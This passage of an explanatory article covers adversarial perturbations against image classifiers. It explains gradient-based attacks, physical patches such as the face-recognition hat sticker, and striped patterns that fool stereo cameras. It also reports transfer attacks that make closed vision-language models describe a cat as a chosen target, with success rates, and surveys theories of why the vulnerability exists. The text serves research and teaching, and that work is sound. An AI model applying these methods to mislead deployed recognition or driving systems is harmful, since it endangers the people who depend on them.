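Here x is the list of pixel values, y the correct label, δ the perturbation and J the loss. The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not a valid picture.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set up the problem the other way round when they first found such perturbations for deep image classifiers. They picked a wrong label t and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

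minimise c × (L2 size of δ)² + J(x + δ, t)

The second term is small when the classifier gives t a high probability. The constant c balances the two aims. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the answer unchanged. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the researchers solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, and searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful perturbation. On ImageNet, people couldn't see the difference between the original and altered pictures. But the method was slow because every picture needed its own long search.

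### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Over a short distance, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The best choice is to raise the value by the full ε if gᵢ is positive and lower it by ε if gᵢ is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method:

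δ = ε × sign(g)

If the gradient of the loss for three input values is 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε is 0.03, the values change by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03. The loss rises by about 0.03 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.024.

That is a tiny gain, but a photograph has far more than three values. Take a linear classifier that chooses between "tabby cat" and "Egyptian cat" from 150,528 pixel values. Every value has a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 in the gap between the two logits, and "tabby cat" leads by 3. With ε at 8/255, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every change reduces the gap, so the total is

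150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each value. Most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

| Change of 8/255 to every value | Typical movement of the gap | Lead of "tabby cat" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signs chosen from the weights | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| Random signs | 0.012 up or down | about 3 |

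The crafted step gives "Egyptian cat" a probability of about 85%, while the random step leaves "tabby cat" at about 95%. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity size and the same L2 size, 12.2. They differ only in their signs, but the crafted one moves the gap between the two classes' scores 388 times as far as a random one typically does. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, 150,528, so it grows with that number. A change of 6/255 per value would have been enough to change the answer, but 5/255 would have fallen just short.

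The straight-line formula is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% with an ε of 0.25. An ε of 0.25 is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. The researchers suspected that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same step to work, and it did. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, with an ε of 0.1.

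The panda labelled "gibbon" also comes from this work. The network was GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and the perturbation changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit picture can store.

### Many small steps

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes. Brightening a pixel by 2/255 may raise the loss, while brightening it by 8/255 may lower it again, in which case a single full-sized step overshoots. Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which credits the method to Madry and colleagues, gives the rule as

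xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(gₜ) )

where xₜ is the picture after t steps, gₜ the gradient at that picture, and α the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves any value that has gone beyond the limit back to the limit. Take a pixel value that was originally 0.500, with an ε of 0.031. If earlier steps have raised it to 0.529 and the next adds 0.004, the result is 0.533, and the projection reduces this to 0.531.

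The search can still get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a larger loss exists elsewhere. Testers usually repeat it from several random starting points within the limit and keep the worst result. Repeating the search makes it much better than the single step at finding errors, especially in networks trained to resist perturbations, and it has become the standard way to measure robust accuracy.

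### Any wrong label or a particular one

The perturbation described so far is untargeted, meaning that the attacker will accept any label other than "tabby cat". The new label is often a closely related one, such as "Egyptian cat", because the nearest decision boundary tends to be with a similar class.

A targeted perturbation has to produce a label chosen in advance, such as "guacamole". The calculation hardly changes. The attacker takes the gradient of the loss for "guacamole" instead of "tabby cat" and moves against it, which lowers the loss and so raises the probability of "guacamole":

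δ = −ε × sign(gradient of J(x, "guacamole"))

A targeted attack is usually harder, since "guacamole" must score higher than every other label, including every kind of cat. Suppose a perturbation lowers the score for "tabby cat" from 8 to 4 and raises the score for "guacamole" from 1 to 5. If "Egyptian cat" scores 6, the targeted attack fails, but the same result would count as a success for an untargeted attack. Success rates for the two kinds of attack therefore can't be compared directly.

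### The cat that a slight zoom restored

Early crafted pictures were fragile and could stop misleading a classifier when resized or turned. OpenAI published a picture of a tabby with a perturbation that made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, answer "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top answer again. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* describes a classifier that labelled an altered picture of a cat "guacamole" when the cat was upright, but recognised the cat when someone turned the picture sideways.

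The linear classifier suggests why. The crafted step works because each change has the right sign for the weight it meets. Zooming or turning the picture moves the changes to other weights and blends neighbouring values. If only a share a of the signs still agree with the weights, the gap moves by

(2a − 1) × 4.7

If half the signs are right, their effects cancel out, as with random noise. To overturn a lead of 3, about 82% of the signs must be right. A perturbation that only just succeeds on the original picture can therefore fail after a very slight change. Zooming interferes much less with the network's recognition of the cat, because the network has learned from many cats of different sizes.

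At the time, this looked like good news for systems that use cameras. A camera never captures an object twice from exactly the same distance and angle, so the perturbation would seldom line up.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, removed most of this protection by including the changes of view in the search. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an altered picture x′ that makes the target label likely on average:

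maximise the average over t of [ ln p(target | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

Each t is a transformation, such as a rotation, an enlargement, a shift or a change of brightness. The constant λ sets the penalty for visible changes. At each step, the program picks a random set of transformations, computes the gradient for each transformed picture, and averages the gradients.

For example, brightening one pixel might raise the log-probability of "guacamole" by 0.03 when the cat is upright and lower it by 0.05 when the cat is tilted. The average effect is −0.01, so the program darkens that pixel, even though this slightly weakens the perturbation for the upright cat. The resulting pattern works fairly well in all the views instead of perfectly in one. This usually requires a larger perturbation, and the more kinds of transformation it has to withstand, the larger it must be.

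OpenAI applied the same idea to its tabby and obtained a picture that kept the wrong label across all the chosen scales, even when only the pixels of the cat itself were allowed to change. Athalye and colleagues measured how well it works in general, using Inception v3 and target labels picked at random:

| Test | Views of each example | Answer was the target label | Answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
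| 1,000 altered photographs | 1,000 simulated | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 altered 3D models | 100 simulated | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

For the 3D models, the program changed the surface colours but not the shape. It calculated how each surface point would appear from a given angle, so it could trace the gradient from the picture back to the surface colours. For the printed objects, the random transformations also included camera noise, changes in lighting and the printer's colour errors.

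The network labelled the unaltered photographs correctly in only 70.0% of the simulated views, so those views were hard even without a perturbation. That difficulty doesn't explain the main result, because the network gave the target label in just 0.01% of those views. The printed objects are also convincing evidence, because the network labelled unaltered prints of both correctly every time. But the researchers printed only two objects and had full access to the network's weights, and the baseball results show that success varies a good deal between objects.

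### A sticker on a hat

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can alter a small area of the image as much as they like, instead of altering every pixel slightly. Researchers at Google printed a round, brightly coloured patch that made a classifier answer "toaster" when it lay beside a banana. As one of them told Scientific American, the patch worked by becoming "very salient", much as a sombrero can outweigh the cat beneath it. They trained the patch on many simulated scenes, so it did not depend on a particular banana, angle or kind of light.

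In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a crafted patch on a real hat to attack ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. A system recognises a person if the cosine similarity between the new list and a stored one exceeds a threshold. The similarity is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The threshold for ArcFace ranges from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts.

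The researchers wanted a rectangular paper sticker that would lower the similarity below the threshold. They calculated how the paper would bend around the forehead and tilt with the hat, and projected it onto a photograph of the wearer. They then used the gradient to adjust the sticker's colours, lowering the similarity while penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras reproduce badly. As in the method of Athalye and colleagues, they made small random changes to the bend, angle and position, which helped the sticker work in real photographs.

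To separate the sticker's effect from the hat's, ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a plain hat and then the same hat with a sticker made for them. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5, and nine of the ten scored 0.2 or below, under even the most lenient threshold. By the network's measure, most of them now looked more like one of 1,000 strangers than like themselves. The two smallest effects were on children under ten, whom the network had recognised less well to begin with.

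Many of the stickers resembled raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko think this is because eyebrows are very important for recognising faces, and a sticker above the eyes can only add eyebrows that are too high.

Comparing the stickers with ordinary printed ones of the same size would also have been useful, since any vivid rectangle on the forehead may lower the similarity somewhat. Only four of the ten people were tested with their heads at various angles and in different light. The stickers still worked under these conditions but were less effective, especially when the wearer leaned back and less of the paper was visible.

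### From one network to another

All these methods need a network's gradient, and so its weights. But an attacker can calculate the perturbation using one network and mislead another with it. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that other networks often mislabel the same altered pictures, even if they have a different design or were trained on different pictures. This is called transfer, and the network used for the calculation is called the surrogate.

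Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation made for one network can mislead another because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. In the linear example, if 60% of a second classifier's weights have the same sign as the first's, a perturbation computed for the first moves the second's gap by (2 × 0.6 − 1) × 4.7, or about 0.9. This is far more than random noise achieves but too little to overturn a lead of 3. Doubling ε to 16/255 doubles the movement, which lowers the share of signs that must match to overturn that lead from 82% to 66%. Attackers who rely on transfer therefore often use a larger ε.

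In one of their tests, twelve networks classified handwritten digits together. Perturbations computed against all twelve caused an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against only one caused 87.9%. This is an easy case, because the twelve networks differed only in the random choices made during training. Komkov and Petiushko tried their stickers on other face-recognition networks with different designs and training data. The similarity also fell on those networks, but by less.

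### Transfer to current vision-language models

The makers of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't publish the weights, so outsiders can mislead these models only by transfer or by trial and error. The models also answer in free text, so an attacker has no label probability to raise. Researchers instead pick a target picture, such as a bowl of guacamole. A surrogate such as CLIP turns the cat picture and the guacamole picture into lists of numbers, and the program alters the cat picture until its list resembles the guacamole's. If the closed model represents pictures in a similar way, it should describe the cat as guacamole.

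*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five surrogates at once, so that the perturbation would depend less on any one model's peculiarities. Its method, IAU-FOA, matches parts of the altered and target pictures as well as the whole, and tests each perturbation under random changes of brightness and colour. It takes 300 steps of 1/255, with an ε of 16/255. The researchers made 1,000 altered pictures and asked each closed model to describe them in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then compared these descriptions with the same model's descriptions of the target pictures. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a success. The table compares IAU-FOA with three earlier methods.

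| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| M-Attack | 28.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
| MPCAttack | 45.3% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6% | 77.6% | 82.2% |

Tested with COA alone, GPT-5.5 would have looked almost immune. Random variation in the models' answers can't explain the other rows, because descriptions that matched the target by chance would have raised COA's score in the first row too.

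Jia and colleagues chose three of their method's settings by testing them on these closed models, which may have inflated the results. In August 2026 they tested the method on five newer models that they hadn't used to choose the settings: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 75.0% for the six models in the main test. The lowest rate was 55.7%, for the Luna version of GPT-5.6.

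These success rates depend on the threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a similarity of at least 0.9, which its own method reached on only 3.3% to 15.0% of the pictures, depending on the model. Both studies tested M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and found nearly the same average similarity, 0.26 and 0.27, but the success rate was 21.9% with the threshold at 0.5 and 0.3% with the threshold at 0.9. Crafted pictures thus often make a closed model describe the target's main subject but seldom its details. The higher threshold may be too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture can also differ. Neither success rate includes descriptions that are wrong but don't match the target.

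A surrogate may also rely on different parts of the picture than the closed model does. To address this, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of a picture to see which ones most changed a model's description, then concentrated the perturbation on those parts. The attack succeeded on up to 93% of the pictures when they used only an open model to find these parts, and on up to 97% when they queried the closed model itself. These are the best results among GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The perturbations were moderate in size, with a reported signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a root-mean-square change of less than about 8/255 per value.

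Newer models are not reliably harder to mislead. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), however, found the small versions of GPT-5 more resistant than those of GPT-4.1. The models in that test had to judge whether an altered picture matched an altered caption, which is a different task from describing a picture.

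### Stripes that change the distance

Physical patterns can mislead a system about other things than labels. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) described work on stereo cameras, which vehicles, drones and robots use to judge distance. Two cameras side by side photograph the same scene, and a program finds each point of the left picture in the right one. The nearer the point, the greater its sideways offset between the two pictures:

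distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / offset

For two cameras 0.2 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an offset of 20 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. But if the object has identical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a program may match a stripe with the next one along, find an offset of 25 pixels and place the object at 8 metres.

The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system then judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in neural networks. Even a small pattern could cause this error if it was in the right place.

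Unlike the turtle or the sticker, such a pattern doesn't have to be computed from a network's weights, because the scene itself is ambiguous. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the pattern can also arise without an attacker, for instance in the regular bars of a fence. The university's announcement gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often an ordinary fence would make a car brake.

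## Why do tiny misleading perturbations exist at all?

An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel value, but this doesn't explain why such small changes are enough. Surprisingly, noise too faint for a person to see can fool a network that recognises cats in thousands of poses. Researchers have offered at least half a dozen explanations since 2013, and they still disagree. The proposed causes include the network's arithmetic, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, a shortage of training data, and the pictures themselves.

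### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these perturbations to linearity. In the linear classifier described earlier, changes of 8/255 per value together overturned a lead of 3. The best evidence that this carries over to deep networks is that a single step along the gradient often misleads them.

Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples work where the network's response is far from linear, and that less linear networks are no more robust.

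The linear argument also assumes that the network spreads its weight thinly over very many pixels. Suppose a linear classifier got its lead of 3 from only 100 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.05. The same attack would reduce the lead by 100 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.16. The argument therefore doesn't explain why training produces networks that rely on so many faint clues.

### The geometry of many dimensions

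Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. looked for the cause in the input space. According to Ilyas et al.'s summary of this work, for certain kinds of data every possible decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust on such data.

Even a very accurate classifier can have errors close to almost every picture, as an artificial case shows. Suppose that each of a picture's 150,528 values varied independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two random pictures would then be about 549 apart in L2 distance. If a classifier mislabels 1% of these pictures, a theorem about bell curves guarantees that at least half of all pictures lie within 2.33 of a mislabelled one, and at least 99% lie within 4.65, which is less than 1% of the distance between two random pictures. With more values per picture, random pictures would be even further apart,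 but the 4.65 would stay the same.

Real photographs are not like this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Ilyas and colleagues also object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. If geometry does limit robustness, ordinary networks are still well below that limit.

The number of dimensions may still matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that input dimensionality contributes both to untargeted errors and to errors with a chosen label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead considers the dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network perceives as one class. A picture of a cat can change in a few ways, such as pose, lighting or fur colour, and still look like a cat to a person. If the network still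 answers "cat" when the picture changes in vastly more directions, its set of "cats" probably passes close to pictures of everything else. The paper proposes reducing the number of these directions.

### Too few pictures or too few weights

Another possibility is that networks are trained on enough pictures to become accurate but too few to become robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, where one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values.

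In a numerical example, each of a picture's 150,528 values averages +1 or −1 for the label "tabby", with the signs reversed for the other label. Each value also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, which nearly hides this difference. A classifier trained on a single picture uses that picture's values as its weights. Most of the weights are badly wrong, but their errors largely cancel over so many values, and the classifier labels over 99.9% of new pictures correctly.

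An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can exploit the wrong weights as well as the right ones. The attack moves the total by about four times the usual gap between the labels, so the classifier fails on almost every picture. Averaging about 30 training pictures makes the weights accurate enough for the classifier to withstand the same attack on about 99.9% of pictures.

The number of weights in the network may matter too. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved, for a broad class of data and networks, that a network which fits noisy training labels very closely must be steep somewhere:

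steepness ≥ roughly √(n × d / p)

Steepness is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes, n is the number of training examples, d the number of input values and p the number of weights. Quadrupling the weights halves the minimum steepness. A smooth fit needs about n × d weights. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, each with 150,528 input values, that would be roughly 193 billion weights, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50. The true number is probably much lower, because photographs vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways. The result is also only a lower bound on steepness. Extra weights make a smooth network possible but don't ensure training will find one.

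Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives an example of how fitting wrong labels can make a network easy to fool. The task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. The pictures had slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. To memorise the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to nearly identical pictures. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

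### Boundaries that lie close to the photographs

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Photographs seem to occupy a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible pictures. Training pictures lie on this sheet, so they do little to constrain what the network does just off it.

In a simplified case, each picture consists of two numbers, x and z. Cats have a negative x and dogs a positive one, while z is zero in every photograph. A classifier that answers "dog" when x + 50z is above zero labels every photograph correctly. But raising z by just over 0.02 makes it label a cat at x = −1 a "dog", even though that cat is more than one unit away from any photograph of a dog. No training picture would correct the weight of 50, because z is zero in all of them.

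Tanay and Griffin proposed this explanation, called boundary tilting, in 2016. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a related explanation, in which the boundary runs along the sheet and bends slightly to one side or the other to pass around each group of photographs. A tiny step straight off the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary.

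Steps off the sheet can't account for every adversarial example. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites Stutz and colleagues, who also found some on the sheet. The explanation also makes a doubtful prediction, which Ilyas and colleagues tested. If a perturbation only exploits a region that training left unconstrained, it should contain nothing that would help anyone recognise a real dog.

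### Patterns that people don't notice

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that the network is often responding to real patterns in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that go with the correct label, in test pictures as well as training pictures. People don't notice them, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

They call any number computed from a picture a feature, f(x), scaled so that its average is zero. With two labels, let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if

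average of y × f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each picture:

average of [ lowest y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. The bird feeder described earlier is a misleading clue to "hummingbird", but it doesn't fail that test, because a change of 8/255 can't erase it from the picture.

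The following invented example shows why a network would rely on a fragile pattern. Suppose it tells tabbies from another breed by two independent clues:

| Clue | Average for a tabby | Average for the other breed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ears | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Faint pattern in the fur | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The fur pattern is faint but very consistent. The most accurate classifier weights each clue by its average divided by its squared standard deviation, which gives the ears a weight of 1 and the fur a weight of 125. It makes about 0.4% errors, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses only the ears. If an attacker can change each clue by up to 0.1, the ear value of a typical tabby falls only from 1 to 0.9, but the fur value goes from +0.05 to −0.05, which is the value for the other breed. The classifier's score falls from 7.25 to −5.35, and it gives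 the wrong answer. More training pictures wouldn't help, since the weight of 125 is already the best one for ordinary accuracy.

If such patterns cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training pictures should produce a robust network without any special training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using a network already trained to resist crafted noise. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the robust network's last internal values matched those for the training picture, then gave the altered picture the training picture's label. A new network given only ordinary training on these altered pictures was accurate on the normal test set and kept much of that accuracy under crafted noise. When they used a standard network instead of the robust one to make the altered pictures, the newly trained network had almost no robustness. So the network's design and ordinary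 training can't be the only cause of the vulnerability.

### Learning from pictures with wrong labels

Their best-known experiment reverses the idea and keeps only the fragile patterns as useful clues:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary pictures.
2. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose a wrong label, such as "deer".
3. Add a small crafted perturbation that makes the network answer "deer".
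4. Store the picture with the label "deer". To a person, it is a cat with the wrong label.
5. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.
6. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 size of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 2/255. In one version, the researchers picked the wrong labels at random. In another, they used a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every cat as "deer" and every dog as "frog". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which combines many of ImageNet's animal labels into nine groups.

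| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, but 43.7% is more impressive than that comparison suggests, because the fixed rule pairs the visible shapes with the wrong labels. A network that learned from whiskers and ears would label every normal cat a "deer" and score close to zero. To recognise a normal cat, the new network must have learned what cats have in common from the faint "cat" pattern that the perturbation added to pictures a person would call birds or some other class.

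The same idea explains why perturbations transfer from one network to another. Networks trained separately on similar pictures learn the same useful patterns, so a change to a pattern misleads them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations misled most often when the designs were trained normally. Accidental flaws would explain this less easily because, as the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks, separate programs written in a hurry are unlikely to share the same bug.

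### What other researchers made of it

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, some of which repeated or varied the experiment.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of visible features. When the wrong labels are random, the visible shape doesn't predict the label on average, so even a slight trace of a real cat's outline could help. Goh trained a simple linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random version, it reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 63.3% for Ilyas and colleagues, so part of their result doesn't depend on fragile patterns. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet.) On the fixed-rule version, the linear classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule version is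 therefore much better evidence for Ilyas and colleagues than the 63.3% from the random version.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18 to 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and collected the 18,768 training pictures it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace argues that the first network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned. If it calls a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, the new network can learn to associate green with frogs.

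On this reading, the new network in the original experiment may just have been copying the old one. The original team replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that copying would produce an accurate network only if what it copied was useful for recognising normal pictures, and that this usefulness is what they claim.

Nakkiran's objection goes further: some perturbations teach a new network nothing useful. To make them, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same task, then built each perturbation in steps that pushed the attacked network towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the right one. The resulting perturbations relied only on the attacked network's peculiarities. Nakkiran then tested them on a newly trained network and repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with the fixed rule. The table gives the results for an L-infinity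 limit of 8/255.

| Measurement | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Misled the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Misled a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal pictures after training on perturbed ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels, such as "deer" for cat | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to match the shapes to their wrong labels, as a person would expect. These perturbations mislead the attacked network as reliably as the standard ones, so they produce real adversarial examples, but they contain nothing that helps a network classify normal pictures.

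This result also counts against the strongest form of Wallace's reading. Nakkiran's wrong labels matched the attacked network's answers nearly as often as the standard ones did, but the new network trained on them didn't become accurate on normal pictures. So labels that match an accurate network's mistakes are not enough by themselves to make a new network accurate.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that flaws of this kind exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, only that some do. That narrower claim still holds after the replies, and Nakkiran agrees that standard attacks find such patterns. The patterns matter most when an attacker has no access to the network's weights, because perturbations that lack these patterns hardly transfer to other networks.

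### Many features in too few directions

Ilyas and colleagues say little about how a network stores these patterns. Newer work addresses this question with the idea of superposition. A layer with 512 internal values can hold only 512 features if their directions must all be at right angles to each other, but networks seem to store many more by letting the directions overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes the logits for 1,000 labels from 512 values.

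Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads for feature j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The dot product vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap between two directions and is zero when they are at right angles. Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the overlaps do little harm.

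An attacker can activate many features at once. With 1,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.035. Suppose "tabby" has a strength of 1, and the attacker changes each of the other 999 features by 0.03, always in the direction that lowers the reading for "tabby". The total change is 999 × 0.03 × 0.035, or about 1.05, which is enough to cancel the reading. If the features didn't overlap, the same changes wouldn't affect it. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixels, and it explains why a perturbation can look like noise, since the features it changes don't have to be related to cats.

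Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is active less often, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the data. Perturbations did more damage when a network stored more features per internal value, except for one dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist perturbations made them store fewer features.

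In real networks, the evidence is less direct because nobody can yet directly control how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list. These tools worked better on versions of ResNet-18 trained to resist crafted noise, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. In the last stage of the standard version, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average, while a picture altered in many small steps activated 351. But a network that had stopped using fragile patterns would also have fewer features to store, so the theory of Ilyas and colleagues also predicts that the tools would work better on the resistant versions.

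Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best perturbation for small linear networks from the overlaps, and it closely matched what projected gradient descent found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is partly expected, since the best perturbation for a linear network is simply its gradient, which the search follows. Their result on transfer is more informative. The share of perturbations that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. They also report the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers trained on small images. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

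### Are people immune?

All these explanations start from the observation that these perturbations don't mislead people. But if the perturbations contain real information about the wrong label, people might be slightly sensitive to them too.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. The viewer then pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers crafted the perturbations on ten networks at once, after blurring the picture as the eye does, most strongly towards the edges. The perturbations, at 32/255, were large enough to see but didn't generally change what the picture showed to someone with time to look.

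To test whether the crafted perturbation did more than make pictures harder to recognise, the researchers also added it upside down. The upside-down version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate with the crafted perturbation than with clean pictures, and 22 were less accurate with it than with the upside-down one. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data, since the numbers of participants match. They estimate that the crafted version raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down one.

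In another test, neither answer offered was right. A viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone wouldn't explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. In their most telling experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side, for example an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others, so someone who always chose the sharper or more distorted copy would score no better than chance. Across all perturbation sizes, people chose the copy perturbed towards the category in the question about 5 to 7 percentage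 points more often than the 50% expected by chance.

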